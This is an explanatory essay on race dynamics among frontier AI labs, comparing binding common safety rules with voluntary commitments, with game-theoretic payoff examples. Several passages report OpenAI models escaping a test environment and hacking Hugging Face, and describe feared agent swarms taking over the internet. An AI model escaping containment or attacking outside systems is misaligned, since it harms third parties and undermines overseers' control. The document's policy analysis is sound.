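# Binding safety rules for all frontier AI labs at once as an answer to racing

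## What frontier labs are, why they race, and what a common rule would be

A frontier lab, or frontier developer, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Training at that level takes so much computing power and money that only a handful of companies do it, and they compete for the same customers, investors and staff. Executives and researchers at several of these labs say the competition pushes them to move faster than their safety work allows, and that a company that slowed down alone would lose its place to a rival. One proposed answer is a common rule, a legal requirement that applies to every frontier lab in a jurisdiction at the same time.

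### The companies and what they compete for

Three American companies lead in late 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; and Google, whose Google DeepMind division makes Gemini. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index, scored Anthropic's best model at 58 on 27 October, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. The order can shift within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that by 18 November Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks and reached 61, but was still third behind newer models from the other two. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (SpaceXAI in some listings) and Thinking Machines also train large models in the United States.

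The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi. Moonshot's best model scored 46 on the October index, 12 points below the leader, and the best from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32. The DeepSeek and Z.ai models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run or alter a copy. How far behind China looks depends a good deal on the measure. On Arena, a website where users vote blind between two models' answers, an Alibaba model ranked ninth for front-end coding in late November, just ahead of one of OpenAI's. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reprinted that table with the warning that votes record users' taste and not absolute ability. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral AI of Paris, is not in the top ten of that table or of Arena's general one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American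 company.

Being near the front is worth a lot of money. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, after revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reported from the company's filing that its annualised revenue (roughly, a recent month's sales times twelve) was $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. These figures don't prove that customers pay for a lab being first rather than for its models being good. There is some evidence that a new top model brings in money quickly. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cited a Reuters source as saying that OpenAI told investors its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6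 Astra. This deserves only modest weight because it is a secondhand account of a company's pitch to investors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year and may be only six months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic had just announced, would use up half of a three-month lead.

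### Why a lab hesitates to slow down alone

Suppose a lab can cut two months of testing from its next release. It would then sell the better model two months sooner and keep all the extra revenue. It would also slightly raise the chance of a serious accident, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or one that its developers can't control, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Every lab faces the same choice. Each may decide to cut testing, and together they end up creating more danger than any of them would have chosen for the group.

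By contrast, a lab that delays for safety bears the full loss of sales and competitive position alone, while everyone shares any safety gained. That gain may be small if its rivals don't slow down too. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Race dynamics is the usual name for the resulting pressure on each developer to go faster, or spend less on safety, because its rivals might.

An accident at one lab can also harm its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that the reputational damage from an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, could devastate the whole sector, including companies that had done nothing wrong. So every lab has a selfish reason to want the others to be careful. It may also have a selfish reason to be careful itself, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when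 that reason is strong enough to restrain profit-seeking firms without government intervention.

A lab that knew its rivals were being careful might cut corners anyway, since a careful rival is easier to overtake. Game theorists call that situation a prisoner's dilemma, and in a one-off case a bare promise won't solve it, because everyone gains by breaking theirs. Or the lab might prefer to be careful as long as the others are, and race only because it can't be sure of them. That is an assurance game, and good information might be enough to solve it. OpenAI's account of its own position sounds more like the assurance game, though a company has good reason to describe itself that way. It said on 30 November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam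 Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported.

Competition doesn't necessarily make AI less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the collective-action problem in much the same terms, but adds that legal liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. For example, a bank choosing a model to handle its accounts will probably pay more for a more reliable one.

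### Two ways of falling behind

People in this debate use "falling behind" in two senses without always distinguishing them. A follower is a developer that is behind the leader in capability. A laggard is a developer whose safety practices are weaker than its rivals', and even the company with the best model can be one. Moonshot's score of 46 on the October index made it a follower, but the score doesn't measure how well the company tests its models or guards them against theft.

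Being a follower may tempt a company to become a laggard. Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were losing a simulated race leaned more towards the unsafe option. A lab that says it must not fall behind is afraid of becoming a follower, but the public has more to fear from laggards. A common rule is meant to make laggards more careful without turning careful companies into followers. It doesn't help existing followers catch up, and it could make catching up harder if compliance costs small companies proportionally more.

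### What the labs have promised already

Much of the labs' safety work rests on voluntary commitments, which no court or regulator can enforce as law. The most developed kind is the frontier safety framework, a developer's own published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving an untrained person real help with a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model reaches the named level, the company is supposed to have certain protections in place before going further, such as tighter security around the model's parameters or filters on its output. The company writes the policy, judges whether a model has reached the level, and can amend the policy later. Labs also make commitments outside these frameworks. Anthropic,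 for example, now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei welcomes such promises but argues that one company backing out is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Binding, uniform and simultaneous

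The phrase "binding rules for all labs at once" contains several conditions, and a measure can meet some of them without the others.

A rule is binding if a public authority can penalise a company for breaking it or order the company to comply, for example by imposing a fine, blocking a model's release or stopping a training run. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter. Anthropic took in nearly $7 billion a month at its October rate, so a fine of a few million dollars would be small compared with the value of releasing a model a month early. An order blocking the release would remove that gain.

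A uniform rule gives each developer the same duties. Laws often define who counts as a developer by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The same duties can still burden some developers more than others. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported an objection from David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan and startups can't.

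Simultaneous means the duties start for everyone on the same date, so no company has to move first and find out afterwards whether the others followed.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers several companies at once, but it is voluntary, so nobody can punish a signatory for ignoring it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump, and it deals largely with measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A regulator's order against a single company would bind that company and no other. Rules in the United States can also vary by state, unless Congress displaces state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption. Amodei wants a federal minimum that states may exceed, which would hold every lab to the same minimum while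 letting additional duties differ from state to state.

### Safety floors and speed limits

A common rule could set a safety floor or a speed limit. A safety floor is a minimum of testing, security, reporting or safeguards that every developer must meet. A lab that meets that minimum may go as fast as it likes. A speed limit restricts the pace of development directly, whatever the lab's safety record.

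Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes both kinds in one law. Three of his five principles belong to the floor: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's models or audit its safety practice, and embedded ones work inside the company with access like an employee's. Another principle is a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. It would work mainly by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained, more capable model may help develop the next one. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a reactor.

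His remaining principle is pacing, deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. The authorities could block training or release when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would similarly require labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and would set a moving cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Vague versions of pacing are easy to endorse. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed in September that the phrase can mean almost anything until somebody sets a timetable.

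Floors and speed limits act on different parts of the race. A floor stops labs from competing by skipping safety work, but it leaves the reward for arriving first intact, and labs may race to meet the minimum. A speed limit gives labs more time, but a lab could waste it. In practice the two overlap, because mandatory tests take weeks and a model that fails them has to wait. A prohibition is the strictest option. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human capabilities. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

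### National and international rules

A national rule binds the developers within one state's reach. For the United States, that would include all three top labs, so a federal law could do a lot about the race among them. It would have far less power over Moonshot or DeepSeek. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond a state's borders. An international rule would require governments to agree on equivalent duties and impose them at home. It would also require verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

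### The positions and where they divide

Four positions run through the debate, and some people hold more than one of them:

- Amodei and others want national law to bind every frontier developer, because, in his words, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".
- Supporters of voluntary restraint want the labs to set shared limits themselves, as in OpenAI's plan, which gives governments no specific role and names no verifier or penalty, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.
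- Opponents of binding national rules, Sacks and Trump among them, argue that such rules would protect the largest companies from competition or cost the United States its lead over China.
- Advocates of an agreement between states start from the point that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made in an open letter, that every country as well as every company faces pressure not to slow down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported.

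Much of the disagreement is about facts. Would competing labs hold back without a law if each could see what the others were doing? Has competition lowered safety at the labs so far? Would the existing laws and bills cover every developer that matters? Would a rule in one country give another country the lead? Could governments check each other's labs well enough to trust an agreement?

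## The case for rules that bind every developer

The argument for a common rule has four premises:

1. Safety work costs a lab time and computing power that it could spend on a more capable model.
2. The prize goes to whichever lab is ahead, while the danger from a bad accident falls on everyone.
3. A lab that slows down alone gives up its place and lowers the total risk very little.
4. A company won't keep a safety pledge for long if it profits from breaking it.

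The conclusion is that only a rule with penalties, covering every developer, will work.

The argument depends most on the claim that the labs' pledges won't hold. The other premises show that the labs share a problem, but companies can sometimes fix a shared problem by agreement. If the labs' agreements held, nobody would need a law. The easiest claim to dispute is that the prize goes to whoever is ahead. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, a lab loses little by delaying and so gains little by breaking a promise to delay.

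### How well the premises hold up

There is decent evidence that safety work is expensive and slows research. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI tightened its security afterwards and said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the new safeguards "require meaningful compute", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Amodei has said that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder, according to Fortune (2025). Companies may exaggerate these burdens, so their size is uncertain. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that safety "does not stand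 in the way of progress", but if that were always true, labs wouldn't need a law to make them do safety work.

The premise about the prize is less certain. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company that arrives first can win customers who find it a nuisance to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But they admitted that this advantage might not exist in AI. A company that arrives second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some research on other industries finds that late movers often do better. They said they were analyzing pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. It isn't clear from the labs' revenue figures how much a three-month delay would cost.

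It is much harder to dispute that the danger falls on everyone. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so they can't punish a careless lab by paying it less. Liability law is also limited, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to damage beyond that amount.

How much a lab achieves by slowing down alone depends on the danger. Suppose three labs each have the same small chance of causing a terrible accident through careless testing. If one becomes perfectly careful and its customers don't leave for the other two, the total danger falls by about a third. But if the worry is that AI in general is improving faster than anyone can learn to control it, one lab's delay hardly matters, because the other two will reach the same capabilities on schedule. Amodei said in June 2026 that labs and countries would all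 have to agree to a pause for it to be effective, according to Good Morning America. The claim that one lab can achieve little alone therefore supports a shared limit on the pace of development better than shared minimum safety standards.

A lab that holds back doesn't always lose its place. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to stay true to its mission, and it still came first on the October index.

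### What a penalty changes

Askell and colleagues give a simple condition for when a lab will do its share of safety work. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. The lab gets $a$ if both are careful, $b$ if it is careful and the rival isn't, $c$ if it cuts corners while the rival is careful, and $d$ if both cut corners. It is rational for the lab to be careful if

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

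Suppose, for illustration, that $a = 3$, $b = 0$, $c = 4$ and $d = 1$. Being careful is then worth $3p$ and cutting corners is worth $3p + 1$. The lab does better by cutting corners however much it trusts its rival, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Changing $c$ to 2 turns it into an assurance game, and the lab will be careful whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the labs play only once, the premise about pledges therefore depends on whether $c$ is bigger than $a$. In repeated games, according to the 2019 paper, a company that cheats also has to worry about later retaliation.

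A penalty works even when $c$ is bigger than $a$. With the original numbers, an expected penalty of 2 for cutting corners would reduce its value to $3p - 1$, which is always less than the value of being careful. The lab no longer has to trust anyone, which I think is the main advantage of a law over a promise.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Any expected penalty above 1 is enough here, so a lab that expects to be caught one time in four would need to face a fine above 4. Inspection and punishment are both necessary. Amodei has compared the evaluators he wants inside AI labs to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

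Under the same payoffs, a rule's effect depends on whether it binds both labs. If it does, each lab gets 3, compared with 1 if there were no rule. A lab that is bound alone gets 0, because it is careful while its rival is careless.

All of this assumes that the government can tell careful labs from careless ones. If it can't, a common rule could require the wrong thing of every lab. Askell and colleagues warned that regulators who can't assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lax, that badly designed regulation can increase danger, and that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily.

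### From cooperation to compulsion, 2019 to 2026

The 2019 paper mostly recommended ways to help companies cooperate, such as shared research and more openness to oversight, and did not call for a new law. But it also asked why drug companies, which also profit from getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. It said the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces had together raised the minimum level of safety to an acceptable one.

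They also compared two industries that police themselves. America's nuclear operators have an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and its chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and they suggested this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions. Two industries are a small sample, but they give the premise about pledges some support from outside AI.

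The argument became political in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. In July 2023, seven leading companies announced voluntary commitments, and within days Amodei (2023) testified about AI risks to a Senate committee. His recommendations included a "testing and auditing regime", according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

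Anthropic then supported weaker rules for a couple of years. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, so the company backed laws that made labs disclose their safety procedures. OpenAI lobbied against California's disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025. By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough, and Anthropic published a draft bill that would let the government block dangerous models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI also published detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI around that time, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

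In September Amodei wrote that regulation was the most effective way to slow the frontier because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", which is close to the conclusion of the argument above. Some people accept the argument but distrust the companies that make it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

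### OpenAI's call of 9 September

Lehane asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned. Capability-based means that a developer's duties would depend on what its models can do. His outline of a federal framework contains:

- common requirements for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity protections;
- clear rules for reporting incidents;
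- greater national preparedness;
- shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

He also wants developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, which violates what people intended or the boundaries they set. If a model breaks into another organisation's protected systems during development, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. The federal safety requirements would apply to the few well-resourced frontier labs and exempt startups and small developers.

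It is unclear whether OpenAI asked for mandatory gates, meaning tests that hold a model back until it passes. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists gates before deployment among the demands. But the only gate Lehane mentions is one OpenAI introduced for its own model, Astra, before using the model more widely inside the company.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the June blueprint behind the September call, comes closest to a legal gate. Under that plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

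This would stop labs from competing by skipping the tests. A lab could still release a model that did badly on them, but it would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Lehane went a little further in September and said governments should set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, though he didn't say who would enforce them.

### The coalition letter of 16 September

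A week later, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, published the letter (ARI, 2026). Other signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies, the Future of Life Institute and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly.

They mainly asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding and enforceable safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, including internal deployment. They wrote that Congress should set a strong minimum and let states add to it, and they called all this the least they would expect from a federal framework.

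The letter's signatories base little of their argument on racing. They complain that AI companies have released products that endanger users and haven't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They say voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. This would be a reason for regulation even if there were only one frontier lab. Someone who rejects the premise about the prize could therefore still accept the letter.

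### Who writes the standard, and what states may add

OpenAI and the coalition both want mandatory requirements but disagree about what labs would have to comply with. Under the June blueprint, each company would write its own safety framework, decide which safeguards were appropriate and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. An independent auditor would check every year whether the company was following its framework and the law's other requirements. CAISI would write standards for the outside assessments. The coalition wants the government to set the safety standards that labs must meet.

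The racing argument supports the coalition's position here. If every lab writes its own framework, a lab can still get ahead by writing a weaker one, and an auditor might confirm that the lab followed it even though it was weak. The reply is that the labs know more about their models than any official does. That is a real difficulty, but it seems to me a better reason to give the government more expertise than to let each lab set its own minimum.

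OpenAI and the coalition also disagree about state laws. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass similar laws first and Congress then turns them into a national one. Under the blueprint, Congress would then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. In July, Lehane (2026) warned about "policy creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and said states shouldn't have to conduct highly technical reviews. He seemed more favourable to state laws in September, when he endorsed four more Californian bills and said that harmonising laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but he didn't withdraw the request for preemption. The coalition opposes trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and Amodei agrees.

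Addressing a race among labs doesn't require preempting state laws. If California imposes an extra duty on every frontier developer that does business there, none of them gains an advantage over the others. OpenAI's better argument for preemption is that engineers and lawyers who are busy reconciling several different laws have less time for safety.

### Why a lab might want to be regulated

In the payoffs above, a lab stuck in a careless race gets 1, but it would get 3 if a law made everyone careful, so even a company that cared only about profit could sincerely want that law. It may also be unable to get the same result by agreement, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

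There are also less flattering reasons to support regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules in California could form a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to more firms. OpenAI made a similar point about compliance costs in 2025, when it wanted fewer state requirements. Supporting regulation might also improve OpenAI's image after the Hugging Face attack, and a mild federal law that displaced tougher state laws could greatly benefit a large lab.

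The labs have mostly not proposed duties that fall on small companies. We'd expect such proposals if their only motive were protection from small competitors. Amodei says Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). In a fuller version of his post, which The Code reprinted, he points out that SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million. The exemption partly answers the startup objection, though it doesn't help a company about to cross that threshold.

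Another test is whether a lab asks for rules that would hurt it. Amodei does fairly well on this, since a government that can block releases could block Anthropic's, and Anthropic has a great deal to lose. OpenAI's blueprint does worse because it leaves the decision to release with the developer. The company's change of mind about SB 53 is harder to interpret. Lehane says OpenAI reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities, but the change also came after an embarrassing incident.

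A company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the chance of legislation before the midterm elections had almost gone. But according to IAPP, OpenAI was lobbying Congress in private as well as in public, which would make little sense if its call for a law were only for show. It was probably trying both to get a law and to make sure that any law suited it.

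The labs' self-interest is therefore a good reason to read their drafts suspiciously, especially the clauses on preemption and on who can stop a release, but not to reject a common rule altogether. The coalition also wants a common rule, and its members don't sell frontier models.

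## The case for voluntary restraint by the labs

Supporters of voluntary restraint dispute the main premise of the case for a law, which is that a company won't keep a safety pledge for long if it profits from breaking it. They think labs have their own reasons to be careful and can act on them much faster than a legislature can. In the strongest version of their case, promises only have to reduce the danger until people know enough to write a good law.

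### Reasons for a lab to hold back

A disaster at a lab would hurt the lab too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is some evidence that a lab will slow down when it's frightened enough. But it took a real attack to frighten OpenAI, and the next one could do much more damage.

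Labs also know their own models better than any official does, and they can rewrite a policy in weeks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature and that premature regulation could be badly designed. In the meantime, he wanted companies to publish rough "if-then commitments", like the ones in frontier safety frameworks, and keep improving them, as they would an early version of a product. He suggested that critics should worry less about the rigour of early versions and more about how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

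He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, according to The American Conservative, so he has a personal stake in whether people trust the labs' policies. The obvious weakness in his argument is that a company that can strengthen a standard in weeks can weaken it just as quickly.

A careful lab may also prompt its rivals to be more careful. Dario Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

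The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will praise its practices whatever they think of them. His bigger objection is that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate", so copying it won't make AI safe. Amodei admits that a lab sets the strongest example when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

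### Promises to governments, 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of joint promises at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

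Some of the promises were specific. In the September edition of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies said they would develop tools to determine whether their system had created a given piece of audio or video. Any watermark or other marker should identify the service or model, but not necessarily the user. Content that nobody would mistake for reality was exempt, as were the default voices of AI assistants. An outsider could check a promise like that fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether a company has tested a model thoroughly enough.

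The companies presented these commitments as an interim measure, saying in July that they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included the leading American labs and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

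This went much further than the 2023 list, because it committed companies in principle to stopping. But each company set its own thresholds, so two signatories could both meet their commitments and still stop at very different levels of danger. The document also named no outside body to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The labs also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. It gives companies somewhere to compare safety practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Unlike the nuclear operators' institute that Askell and colleagues admired, it doesn't inspect its members or have the backing of a regulator.

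### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 tried to deal with the problem of checking. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided the labs used the time to work on alignment. His plan has three steps:

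1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Ordinary testing shows how a model behaves when a lab hands it over, but an evaluator inside the company might also notice that a team had skipped a safeguard, or that a training run had started before the promised security was in place.

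Amodei wrote that passing laws takes time and that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in parallel with legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Altman quickly agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators access like that of employees. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

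OpenAI's pledge is the best example of the Race to the Top so far, because OpenAI publicly matched a competitor's demanding promise when no law required it to. The promise's value depends on how much access evaluators get. According to thezvi, the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property.

Evaluators also may not be independent of the labs. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR, the non-profit that Amodei suggested for the job, says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine points out that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. These ties don't prove that the findings are biased. However, Accenture has a large contract to lose, and a lab can choose a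 lenient evaluator if it makes the choice itself.

In November Anthropic went further on its own. It delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. It said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay.

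Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller than the ones it wants the law to require. Its 14-day wait before letting a new model help with research on future models is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law. There may be several reasons for the difference, but we'd expect it from a lab that can delay only briefly when acting alone.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. AP later listed Altman as OpenAI's signatory. The document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and commits each company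 to four layers of control and audit:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
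- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of its four layers specifies when a company must stop training or hold back a release, or requires it to publish the auditor's findings. The accord also has no penalties or limits on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model that Gan (2026) applied to it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it imposes no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,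 2026).

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each lab's technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the voluntary promises may be enforceable, because the companies made them in public and the Federal Trade Commission could punish a lab that broke them. It adds that audits would help courts tell a reckless company from an unlucky one after an accident.

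The FTC might well be able to act against a lab that falsely claimed to have an external auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a lab's controls weren't "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word. A company that openly withdrew from the accord wouldn't be deceiving anyone about what it did afterwards. Cato itself asks how sustainable the arrangement is, and complains that the text doesn't specify when or how the government may intervene.

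### "We will if they do"

A lab that won't slow down alone can still make a conditional commitment to slow down if the others do. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as saying that it would expect to slow its work, or stop for a while, if its closest rivals did the same and could prove it. A lab that makes this commitment gives up very little if its rivals keep racing, so even a lab that fears losing its place can make it.

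It also changes what a rival can expect to gain. In the prisoner's dilemma from the case for a law, a lab gets 3 if both are careful, 4 if it cuts corners while the other is careful, and 1 if both cut corners. Suppose two labs play this every month, and each promises to be careful until it catches the other cheating, after which it will cut corners for good. Let $\delta$ be the weight a lab gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's, and let $k$ be the number of months before cheating comes to light. A cheat gets 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards. Averaging over time with those weights, a lab does at least as well by keeping its promise when

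$$3 \ge 4(1-\delta^k) + \delta^k, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta^k \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

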